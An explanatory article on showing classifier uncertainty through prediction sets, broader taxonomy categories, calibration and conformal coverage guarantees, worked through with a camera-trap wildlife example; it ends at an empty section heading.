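# Prediction sets and broader categories: showing people how uncertain an AI system is

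## Why show a set or a broader category instead of one answer?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the right label. A single answer would then look more certain than it is, so the system can instead return a prediction set, which contains several candidate labels, or a broader label that covers several specific ones. The choice matters to the overseer, the person who sees the output and makes or approves the decision.

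Ecologists use motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, to take thousands of wildlife photographs, which are often dark or blurred. Software then proposes an animal for each photograph. A small classifier for this task might have six labels: coyote, wolf and dog, which are canines, and lynx, bobcat and cat, which are felines. All six are carnivores. For one night-time photograph, Case A, the classifier gives these probabilities: coyote 0.42, wolf 0.33, dog 0.17, lynx 0.05, bobcat 0.02, cat 0.01.

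### One photograph, six outputs

The simplest report is "coyote", which an ecologist can type straight into a spreadsheet. But it leaves out that, by the model's own figures, the animal is more likely to be something else. "Coyote, 42%" includes that information but doesn't show how the other 58% is divided among other animals. The output would look the same if all of it were on cats.

A top-k list gives the k labels with the highest scores, with the same k for every photograph. With k set at 3, Case A becomes "coyote, wolf, dog", which now includes the wolf. That could matter a good deal in a district with no known wolves. But the length of the list doesn't show how uncertain the system is, since a sharp daylight picture with lynx at 0.97 would also get three names, two of them almost certainly wrong. For this reason, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve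 Human Decision Making*, say that top-k lists offer alternatives but don't quantify uncertainty.

A set of varying size keeps every label whose score passes a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.10, Case A gives coyote, wolf and dog, while the daylight picture gives only lynx, so a longer set signals more doubt. Human experts do something similar unprompted. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, describe a botanist who cannot name a plant from a blurred picture of its flower but can narrow it to a few species. The contents of the set depend on the cut-off, which the overseer usually does not see. At 0.20, dog drops out of the set for Case A. The set also hides how its labels rank. The model scores coyote more than twice as high as dog, but the set does not show this, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out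 that the overseer must find a way to choose between the labels. A hasty reader might even think that the picture contains three animals, when the set lists three candidates for one animal.

"Canine" covers the same three candidates, with a combined probability of 0.92, but doesn't show that coyote is the most likely. The last option is to abstain, or give no answer. The overseer then has to go back to the photograph without even the hint that a feline is unlikely.

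Working systems use most of these forms. Google's *SpeciesNet*, free software for camera-trap images, records the five highest-scoring labels with their scores but gives a single label as its final answer. When no species scores well enough, that label can be the genus, the family or even "animal", and when no rule applies it is "unknown". Birch and Morris (2026) report in *Where wild things roam* that Idaho's wildlife agency runs the software before people verify the identifications. An older rule fits Case A almost exactly. Wildlife Insights (2020), an online platform for such images, announced that when no species passed 65%, it would show the first broader level whose summed confidence did. Coyote fails at 42% and canine passes at 92%, so the screen would show the canine family. Before the change, it would have abstained by showing "No CV Results" (CV stands for computer vision).

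### False precision

An answer has false precision when it is more precise than the knowledge behind it. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a forecaster who makes a quick guess that the chance of a UN famine declaration is 12%. The figure could imply accuracy to the nearest percent. Case A could have the same problem in both parts of its answer. "Coyote" names a species, when the photograph may only support naming a family, and "42%" suggests that the model's estimate is precise to the nearest percent.

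An overly precise answer does harm because of what listeners infer from it. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that the precision of an estimate signals how large an error to expect, so they measure a miss relative to the width of the range given. The United Nations had 159 members in 1987. Guesses of "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" would both be wrong, by nearly the same distance from the middle of their ranges, but the first would miss by about one and a half times its width and the second by fourteen times. Answering only "coyote" when the animal is a wolf is an error like the second guess.

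A less precise answer helps only when readers know that the imprecision reflects doubt, and roughly how much. If a forecaster rounds 12% to 10%, readers cannot tell whether 10% is a rounded guess or a considered estimate, and as Lewis observes, ordinary language has few words for degrees of uncertainty.

### Why a score of 0.42 need not mean 42%

The percentage may also be wrong. The last layer of a neural network gives each label a number of any size, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Hullman and colleagues prefer to call them "pseudoprobabilities" because the formula doesn't tie the scores to how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if its scores do match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions,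 each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

Training can push a network's scores above its actual accuracy. Networks of this type commonly learn by reducing a penalty, the negative logarithm of the score on the true label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by raising its scores. Raising the true label's score from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. Large networks have the capacity to keep doing this. Guo and colleagues suggest that this explains why the networks of their time were overconfident, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

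Confidence scores can also be too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes more recent image models as underconfident on images that resemble their training data. It adds that confidence generally rises relative to accuracy on unfamiliar images. Readers therefore can't correct for the error by lowering every score by the same amount.

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the last-layer numbers by a constant before softmax. Dividing by 2 in Case A keeps the six animals in the same order but lowers the probability of coyote from 0.42 to 0.31 and of canine from 0.92 to 0.78. Only labelled photographs can show which probabilities are closer to the truth. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) write in *Beyond accuracy* that users often treat camera-trap models' scores as probabilities without justification, but that suitable methods can make the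 scores very well calibrated. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, is more cautious about its own confidence scores and distinguishes them from accuracy, because a detector can be confidently wrong. The calculations in Case A assume that the classifier's probabilities are correct, which a real project would have to check first.

### Listing alternatives and naming something broader

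A taxonomy arranges labels so that broader ones contain narrower ones. Every label is a node, and the most specific nodes are leaves. In the example, the six animals are the leaves, and canine, feline and carnivore are nodes above them. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues count a label as correct if it is the true leaf or any node above it. For a photograph of a wolf, "wolf", "canine" and "carnivore" are correct, but "dog" is not. The probability of a broader node is the sum of its leaves' probabilities, so the probability of canine is 0.42 + 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.92.

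A list can express any combination of leaves, including those for which the taxonomy has no category. In Case A, the list "coyote, wolf, dog" and the category "canine" happen to cover the same three leaves, so within this taxonomy they are either both right or both wrong. But if only coyote and wolf remain, the narrowest category that contains them is still canine, which also includes dog. If a blurred picture leaves coyote and lynx, the narrowest category is carnivore, which rules out nothing.

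A category can still be one word when a classifier covers thousands of species and a list might contain dozens of names. The everyday meaning of that word can also include animals the classifier has no label for. If the animal is a fox, which is not one of the classifier's six labels, every name on the list is wrong, but a zoologist would still call the animal a canine. The probabilities in Case A don't measure the risk that the correct label is missing, because the six scores add up to 1 even when it is.

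The size of a plain list is the number of labels in it. When an output can include broader nodes, size can mean either the number of names shown or the number of leaves they leave open. "Canine" is one name that leaves three leaves open, while the list of three has three names and three leaves. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) compares outputs limited to a single node with outputs built from several, which can leave fewer leaves open but are harder to compute. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) allows any mix of specific and broad nodes. In Case A, a mixed output could be "canine or lynx", with two names, four leaves and a probability of 0.97.

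### Being right and being informative

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. If software returns sets for 1,000 photographs and 900 of the sets contain the right animal, coverage is 90% and the error rate is 10%. Coverage describes all 1,000 photographs, unlike the 0.92 that the model assigns to "canine" for one of them.

High coverage alone is easy to get. A system that answers "carnivore" every time, or lists all six animals, is always right but useless. Yaniv and Foster describe a forecaster who considers predicting next year's inflation as "5%", "4–6%" or "2–20%". The widest range is the most likely to be correct, but few clients would appreciate it. In an earlier paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, they named the two competing aims accuracy and informativeness. Chzhen and colleagues frame the choice for classifiers in nearly the same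 way, as a trade-off between error rate and set size, and hold that no single balance is best for every application.

Deng and colleagues put informativeness into numbers. Before seeing the photograph, treat all the leaves as equally likely. If the taxonomy has N leaves and the answer leaves m of them open, a correct answer is worth log₂ N − log₂ m bits, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. They apply the measure to single nodes, but it extends naturally to lists. For Case A it gives:

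| Output | Probability of being right | Leaves left open | Bits if right | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coyote | 0.42 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| coyote or wolf | 0.75 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| canine, or the list of three | 0.92 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| carnivore, or all six | 1.00 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the answers by expected bits alone would put the pair above "coyote" and "coyote" above "canine", even though "coyote" is probably wrong. An overseer who wants at least a 0.90 chance of being right about this photograph has to reject the first two rows and accept a less specific answer. Deng and colleagues also fix the required accuracy first, then look for the most specific answers that meet it.

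Measuring information in bits also gives every leaf category equal weight, but people with a particular task usually care about some distinctions more than others. Even a reliable answer of "canine" is little help to a ranger who must warn sheep farmers about wolves, though it is enough for a biologist counting wild cats. Like the ranger, a doctor may need something more specific than a broad category. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) imagine a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. If a system returns only "B", the doctor has a diagnosis to accept or doubt, while the set "B or D" helps the doctor choose further tests to distinguish the two.

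### Origins

Abstention is the oldest of these outputs in the research literature. C. K. Chow analysed it from 1957 as a "reject option" for classifiers. Chzhen and colleagues credit the idea of returning a set of candidates to Grycko in 1993, and they count Ha's 1996 work on balancing errors against the number of labels returned among the first formal treatments. Conformal prediction developed separately. Bellotti and Zhao trace it to Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group in the 1990s, including an early paper with Vladimir Vapnik. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book that is still the standard reference. Their method uses labelled examples to choose the cut-off for including a label in the set, and it guarantees coverage on average even when the model's scores are poorly calibrated.

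## How is a prediction set built, and what does its guarantee promise?

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form of conformal prediction. It leaves a trained classifier unchanged and uses a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training (hence "split"). The user chooses the permitted error rate, α. If α is 0.10, the target coverage is 90%.

### From 19 photographs to a cut-off

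Suppose an ecologist has identified the animals in 19 photographs from the same cameras that took Case A. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure that takes only a few lines of code:

1. Run the classifier on each calibration photograph and compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a label fits the photograph according to the model. The simplest is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If the animal is a wolf and the classifier gave "wolf" 0.90, the score is 0.10.
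2. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off. The brackets mean rounding up. Here 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores.
3. For a new photograph, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one. Keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 19 scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.96. The cut-off is the 18th, 0.85. In Case A, coyote scores 0.58, wolf 0.67, dog 0.83, lynx 0.95, bobcat 0.98 and cat 0.99, so the set is coyote, wolf and dog. A score of at most 0.85 is the same as a probability of at least 0.15. The cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.20 used earlier for Case A were arbitrary, but the 0.15 comes from the classifier's record on labelled photographs.

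Other error rates give other sets from the same 19 scores:

| Error rate α | Position of the cut-off | Cut-off | Set for Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20th (does not exist) | none | all six animals |
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.96 | coyote, wolf, dog, lynx |
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.85 | coyote, wolf, dog |
| 0.20 | 16th | 0.68 | coyote, wolf |
| 0.25 | 15th | 0.60 | coyote |
| 0.30 | 14th | 0.52 | empty |

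At α = 0.04 there is no 20th score to use as a cutoff, so the procedure returns every label. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n+1), so a 90% target needs at least nine calibration examples and a 99% target needs at least 99. At α = 0.30 even coyote is excluded, leaving an empty set that is certain to miss the true label. A developer can prevent empty sets by always keeping the top label, which never lowers coverage.

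### Why the set contains the right animal nine times in ten

The guarantee rests on one assumption, that the calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Informally, someone who received all 20 photographs in a shuffled pile could not tell which one was new. Independent draws from one fixed population meet this condition. So do random draws without replacement from a finite archive, even though each draw affects the next.

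Imagine that someone knows the true animal in the new photograph and computes its score. There are now 20 scores, and the same fixed classifier produced all of them. Because the photographs are exchangeable, so are the scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. (Assume for now that no two scores are equal.)

The true animal is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. In that case at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it ranks 18th or lower among all 20. Eighteen of the 20 equally likely ranks meet this condition, and 18/20 is 90%. For any n and any α of at least 1/(n+1), the same reasoning gives

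P(the set contains the true label) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

If no scores are equal, rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1) to coverage, so coverage is only slightly above the target when n is large. Equal scores can raise coverage further, but they can't push it below the target.

The "+1" matters when there are few examples. With 10 calibration photographs, 90% of 10 is 9, and a cut-off at the ninth smallest score would cover only 9/11 of new cases, or about 82%. The formula instead gives ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, and a cut-off at the tenth smallest score covers 10/11, or about 91%.

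The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a bad model produces useless sets. If the scores were pure noise, coverage would still be 90%, but each of the six animals would be in the set about 90% of the time, whatever the photograph showed, and the average set would name 5.4 of them.

The proof requires that the classifier, the score and α are all fixed before calibration. An ecologist who tried every row of the table and kept the most convenient list would lose the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a similar case as an exercise in their textbook, in which a developer calibrates two models and loses the guarantee just by keeping the one with the smaller errors on the calibration data.

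### Adaptive scores, empty sets and very long ones

The score 1 − p puts the same probability cut-off on every photograph. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard kinds of case too rarely and easy kinds too often. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) write in *Knowing what you know* that typical conformal methods serve easy examples while "essentially ignoring difficult examples". The true label in a clear photograph usually has nearly all the probability and easily passes the 0.15 cut-off, but in a murky one the probability may be spread so thinly that the true label falls below it.

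*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) starts from an ideal forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For a 90% target, the forecaster would add labels in order, from most to least probable, until their total reached 0.90. In Case A the running total is 0.42 after coyote, 0.75 after wolf and 0.92 after dog, so the list would stop at dog. A real classifier's probabilities are somewhat wrong, so stopping at 0.90 might include the true label in only 80% of cases. The paper's method, adaptive prediction sets (APS), uses the running total as the nonconformity score and the calibration examples to set the stopping point. For an overconfident classifier, that point might be 0.96.

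The researchers tested APS on simulated data with ten labels and measured coverage in the slice of cases where it was worst. With one common type of classifier, APS stayed close to 90% even there. Earlier conformal methods fell well short even when given the true probabilities, so a better classifier alone would not have fixed their uneven coverage.

Adding whole labels usually overshoots the target a little, as 0.92 does in Case A. To hit the target exactly, Romano and colleagues sometimes drop the last label at random, with a probability equal to the overshoot divided by that label's own probability. With a stopping point of 0.90, they would drop dog about 12% of the time (0.02/0.17). This rule can leave the set empty for a very clear photograph. If lynx has a probability of 0.97, it overshoots by 0.07 as the first label, and the rule removes it about 7% of the time. An overseer would probably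 read the empty set as great doubt, when it came from a random draw on an easy case. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simpler version that always keeps the label that takes the total past the stopping point, so its sets are never empty and cover slightly more than the target.

APS has a different problem when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier gives most of those categories tiny probabilities, and their order is largely random. If the true label ranks low among these unlikely categories in 5% of the calibration cases, a set with 95% coverage has to include labels far down the ranking.

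Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), a variant of APS, add a penalty to a label's score for each place it ranks below a chosen position. With a penalty of 0.01 per place after the fifth, the label in 50th place scores 0.45 higher than it would under APS. The few calibration cases whose true label ranks very low then get extreme scores and become part of the permitted 10% of misses, so they no longer enlarge the sets for other photographs. For one network at a 90% target, the average set shrank from 19 labels to 2. The guarantee still holds because the penalised total is another nonconformity score, but the sets are now more likely to miss true labels that rank very low.

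Sets can still be too long to use. The MIT CSAIL news article *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* gives the example of a classifier for 10,000 species that returns 200 candidates for one picture. It reports that averaging a classifier's predictions over cropped, flipped and zoomed copies of each image before calibration made sets 10 to 30% smaller at the same coverage. A 30% reduction would still leave 140 candidates in the species example.

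### An average can hide the hard cases

The rank argument proves marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Suppose that of 1,000 new photographs, 800 are easy daytime pictures and 200 are hard night-time ones. If the sets contain the right animal for 98% of the daytime pictures and 58% of the night-time ones, they contain it for 784 + 116 = 900 pictures, so marginal coverage is exactly the promised 90%. But an ecologist who identifies the daytime animals unaided and uses the software only for the night-time pictures will get sets that omit the right animal 42% of the time.

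The guarantee above doesn't extend to conditional coverage, which is coverage within a group of cases or for a particular input. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have 90% marginal coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised its training examples and learned nothing general. If 90% of later cases are repeats of those examples, the model's sets can reach 90% coverage while failing on every new case.

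A developer can look for such gaps with another batch of labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage in each known group, such as each age band, and among sets of each size, then checking the lowest figure. The check by size works even when nobody knows which groups to worry about. It could show that one-animal lists include the right animal 97% of the time and five-animal lists only 70%. That would matter a good deal to an overseer, who can see each list's length but usually not the average coverage.

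### Why no method can promise 90% for every photograph

An overseer would prefer a guarantee that the set for each particular photograph has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct animal, whatever the photograph looks like. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs. The proof applies when exactly the same input practically never occurs twice, which is generally true of photographs.

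Suppose some method did keep the promise for every possible population of photographs. Pick one photograph, such as Case A, and an unlikely label, such as cat. Imagine a second population identical to the real one, except that one time in a billion the camera produces exactly this photograph and the animal is a cat. In that population the photograph always shows a cat, so the method has to include "cat" in its set at least 90% of the time.

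But the method learns about the population only from labelled examples. The chance that any of the 999 examples comes from the billion-to-one addition is less than one in a million. The method therefore can't distinguish the two populations, so it must include "cat" about 90% of the time in the real one too. The rarer the addition, the closer this figure gets to exactly 90%.

The same argument applies to every label and every photograph. Each of the six animals must appear in the set at least 90% of the time, so the average set contains at least 5.4 animals. A developer could do as well by ignoring the photographs and returning all six animals 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

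The result holds for well-behaved populations as well as strange ones, so a method that meets the guarantee for every population must give useless answers even for the well-behaved ones. An assumption can avoid this, for example that similar photographs have similar label probabilities, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the assumption.

### What coverage for each group costs

A developer can guarantee coverage for each group because a group contains many cases to learn from. The developer defines the groups in advance, such as day and night, and computes a separate cut-off from each group's calibration photographs. The rank argument then applies within each group. In the example above, the night-time lists would grow until they covered 90%, and the daytime lists, which currently cover more than 90%, could shrink.

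Calibrating separately for each group requires more labelled data, as Hullman and colleagues point out. A developer who wants 1,000 calibration photographs for each of 20 camera sites has to label 20,000. Dividing each site into day and night doubles that to 40,000. The software also has to know which group a new photograph belongs to before it builds the set. A time stamp shows whether a photograph was taken at night, but not whether it is hard to classify.

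A developer can also ask for coverage by true label, so that the sets contain "wolf" in at least 90% of the photographs that show wolves. Since the true animal in a new photograph is unknown, the software compares each candidate's score with a cut-off calculated from calibration photographs of that animal. This protects rare animals, whose poor coverage would be hidden by an overall average. But a 90% target needs at least nine calibration photographs of each species. The procedure can never exclude a species with fewer, so a classifier with hundreds of such species would include all of them in every set.

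### Luck in the calibration draw

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. A team that labels 19 photographs, computes a cut-off and uses it for years has a fixed long-run coverage, which may be well above or below 90%. If the examples are independent draws, the scores have no ties and (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, this long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

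For α = 0.10, the standard deviation of coverage is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration examples and 0.95 points with 999. With 19, coverage has about a 20% chance of falling below 85% and about an 8% chance of falling below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. The same arithmetic applies within groups. If 1,000 photographs are split evenly among 20 sites, each site gets 50, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points.

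Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this variation undermines a popular selling point for hospitals with few labelled cases, that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size. The guarantee is about average coverage over many calibrations, each with fresh data, but a hospital is likely to calibrate once and then use the system on many patients. They tested this on microscope images of colon tissue with nine tissue types and a 90% target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200, this shortfall disappeared.

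The critique's first figure agrees with the theory. With 10 examples, the cut-off is the largest of the 10 scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all 10 scores come from the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The experiment therefore confirms known mathematics, and the useful part of the critique is its account of how people use the method. "Valid for any sample size" is true of average coverage across calibration sets, but a clinic with one small set could easily take it as a statement about its own system.

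If the examples are drawn independently, one can choose a stricter error rate so that coverage falls below the target for only a small share of calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how in the textbook. With 29 examples, for instance, using the largest score as the cut-off gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The lists get longer, though, because average coverage rises to 29/30, or about 97%.

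Larger calibration sets take more expert time. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduce the checking needed for systems that return ranked candidates, such as a search engine that returns passages. The nonconformity score of a question is the rank of its first relevant passage, and a person has to read down the list to find it. But the cut-off is only one of the sorted scores, so some of the others can stay unknown. In their example, there are five questions and the cut-off is the fourth smallest score. One question has its first relevant passage in first place, and three have theirs in second place. The cut-off is therefore two, whatever the fifth question's score is, and finding it takes nine checks instead of 17. In their tests on search, mathematical solutions and model settings, checking all the lists rank by rank took 15 to 82% fewer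 checks than going through one list at a time, and produced identical prediction sets.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

If new photographs differ systematically from the calibration photographs, they are no longer exchangeable and the rank argument fails. Even a change in the proportion of day and night photographs is enough. With coverage at 98% by day and 58% by night, overall coverage is 90% when a fifth of the photographs are taken at night. If that share rises to half, as it might in winter, coverage falls to (98 + 58)/2 = 78% with the same classifier and cut-off, and nothing on the screen would show the drop.

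A developer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by weighting the calibration photographs. Night-time photographs have gone from 20% to 50% of the total, so each one in the calibration set counts 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 times. Each daytime photograph counts 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 times. Setting the cut-off from the weighted scores restores 90% coverage on average for the winter mix. Angelopoulos and Bates call this a somewhat restricted case, because the change in the inputs must be known and the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same. If wolves move into the district, the same dim outline becomes more likely to be a wolf, and weights based on the time of day won't correct for that. No cut-off would help with foxes either, because they have no label.

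When the data change gradually, the developer can give recent calibration examples more weight. A theorem limits how much coverage can be lost to the change, but the limit depends on how far each old example's distribution is from the new one, which nobody knows exactly. Hullman and colleagues also mention online methods, which keep adjusting the cut-off in response to recent misses. These methods are practical only where someone soon finds out the right answer.

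Zhou and colleagues address changes of an unknown kind, such as fraudsters inventing new tactics. Their method, audited conformal prediction, still needs a small labelled sample from the new population. Part of the sample is used to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the old model's top answer is correct. Suppose the only possible labels are "fraud" and "no fraud", and the old model's top answer is "fraud". If the audit model's estimate of the chance that this is correct is 0.7, the new probabilities are 0.7 for fraud and 0.3 for no fraud. The rest of the sample is the calibration set for these new probabilities.

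The method guarantees marginal coverage in the new population. In experiments, it also substantially improved coverage of the difficult cases, though this version doesn't guarantee that. A second version guarantees coverage within groups defined by how reliable the audit model predicts the old model will be. "Unknown" here means that nobody has to describe how the data changed. Someone still has to label new cases, and the guarantee no longer holds if the population changes again.

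Without new labels, coverage may hold up reasonably well, but nothing guarantees it. In a blog post about an experiment with altered images, Jessica Hullman reports that sets built for 95% coverage still achieved more than 80%. A different alteration could have produced much lower coverage.

### What "95%" means on the screen

Suppose the software shows "coyote, wolf, dog" with the note "95% coverage". The 95% describes how often the procedure produces a set that includes the correct animal, over many photographs and many possible calibration sets. It is natural, but wrong, to read it as the probability that the animal in this photograph is one of the three. Hullman and colleagues found this mistake even in research articles, some of which describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare it to a well-known error about confidence intervals.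 A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, but many people, including researchers, take 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains it.

The mistake is easy to see with extreme sets. For Case A in the table above, a procedure with 70% coverage returned an empty set, which cannot contain the animal. A set listing all six animals must contain it, whatever the stated coverage, as long as the animal is one of the six. Between these extremes, a single "lynx" for a sharp daylight picture and a list of three animals for a blurred one would both carry the same "95%", although their chances of missing the right animal could be very different.

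The classifier's total of 0.92 for the three canines does refer to this photograph, but it comes with no guarantee. What an overseer can reasonably infer from the two figures together is a separate problem.

An accurate note could read: "In a test on 1,000 photographs from these cameras, lists made this way included the right animal about 95% of the time. At night the figure was 88%. This list may be one of the misses." These numbers are examples. The real ones should come from labelled photographs outside the calibration set, because the procedure picks its cut-off to fit the calibration photographs. "Lists made this way" is safer than "lists like this one", which a reader could take to mean lists of three canines. The note should also name the cameras and the season of the test, so that an overseer working elsewhere or in another season knows that the figures may not apply.

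## How can a system name a broader category when it is unsure of the exact one?

A system can start at the most likely leaf and move up the tree until the summed probability reaches a threshold. The Wildlife Insights rule worked much like this, with a threshold of 65%. A threshold of 0.90 also gives "canine" for Case A.

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a climbing rule, which names a broader category when the model is unsure of the exact one. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model reads brain scans and gives a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumours. If the model can only name a tumour or abstain, any threshold above 0.33 makes it abstain, and the doctor learns nothing. The climbing rule instead reports "malignant tumour" with a probability of 0.99.

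Adding up probabilities also adds up their errors. In Case A, dividing the last-layer numbers by 2 lowered the probability of canine from 0.92 to 0.78, so the software would answer carnivore instead of canine. Goren and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling before adding the probabilities.

Climbing works well for Case A because nearly all the uncertainty is about which canine the animal is. In Case B, a second night-time photograph, the probabilities are coyote 0.40, lynx 0.33, wolf 0.16, bobcat 0.06, dog 0.03 and cat 0.02. The canines total 0.59 and the felines 0.41, so the software climbs from coyote through canine to carnivore, which rules out none of the six animals. Yet coyote, lynx and wolf alone total 0.89. Several newer methods handle such photographs by allowing one answer to combine nodes from different branches.

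### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.90 makes answers right 90% of the time only if the summed probabilities are calibrated. Developers therefore use labelled examples to set the threshold, and the methods for doing this differ in what they guarantee about new cases.

In 2012, Deng and colleagues used an algorithm called DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search) to find the most specific answers that meet a required accuracy. It scores each node as p × (b + λ), where p is the node's probability, b is its information in bits and λ is a bonus for being right. In Case A, the highest-scoring node is coyote when λ is below 0.33, canine when λ is between 0.33 and 11.5, and carnivore when λ is higher. The search adjusts λ until accuracy meets the target. Goren and colleagues point out that users can't choose a level of confidence that accuracy on new images will also meet the target.

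*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to limit a wide range of errors. The developer defines a loss, a number for how bad a miss is, which must never rise when the set grows. Using the calibration data, the method computes an upper bound on the average loss and picks the smallest sets whose bound stays below a chosen level. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the average loss on new cases is then no higher than that level. For losses between 0 and 1 and n calibration examples, the simplest bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.10, that is 0.034, so guaranteeing an average loss of 0.10 requires an observed average below 0.066. Bates and colleagues recommend tighter bounds in practice.

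Conformal risk control, a related framework, can be applied to labels in a hierarchy. Den Hengst and colleagues describe a version in which the loss is the number of steps in the tree between the label given and the closest label that would have been correct. Answering "coyote" has a loss of 1 if the animal is a wolf, because "canine" would have been right, and 2 if it is a lynx. The guarantee limits how far wrong the answers are on average, but it doesn't determine how often they are wrong. An average loss of 0.1 could mean that one answer in ten is one step off, or that one in twenty is two steps off.

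Goren and colleagues guarantee accuracy itself. For each calibration photograph, they find the lowest threshold at which climbing would have ended at a correct node. If the top label is right, that threshold is zero. If the animal in Case A is a wolf, the threshold is just above 0.42, where the software leaves coyote for canine. If the animal in Case B is a lynx, the threshold is just above 0.59. They then pick one threshold from these numbers the same way split conformal prediction picks its cut-off.

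The resulting long-run accuracy, which here means the same as coverage, is within a margin ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing any three of α, δ, ε and the number of examples determines the fourth. For a 95% target, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.10, the margin is about half a percentage point.

They compared their method with DARTS on 1,115 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, drawing 1,000 calibration sets for each. At a 95% target, accuracy was off by 0.02 percentage points on average, against 0.69 for DARTS. With one of the networks, DARTS answered every image with the top of the tree. At a 99% target the climbing answers were also more specific. On a scale from 0 for the top of the tree to 1 for a leaf, they averaged 0.40 and those of DARTS 0.22. ("Canine" would score 0.39 on the six-animal tree.)

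An alternative to climbing is to search the whole tree for the most specific node that meets the threshold, but raising the threshold can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the animal is a lynx, and the system gives lynx a probability of 0.45, coyote 0.25, wolf 0.20 and dog 0.10. At a threshold of 0.45 the answer is lynx, but at 0.50 it is canine, with a total of 0.55. Climbing avoids this problem because each node on the way up contains the one before.

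Climbing also performed better than the other rule. Goren and colleagues plotted error against specificity for each model and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for better methods. Compared with abstaining, climbing reduced this area by 15% on average, while the other rule reduced it by 7%. Without temperature scaling, climbing reduced it by only 8%.

### Combining several nodes

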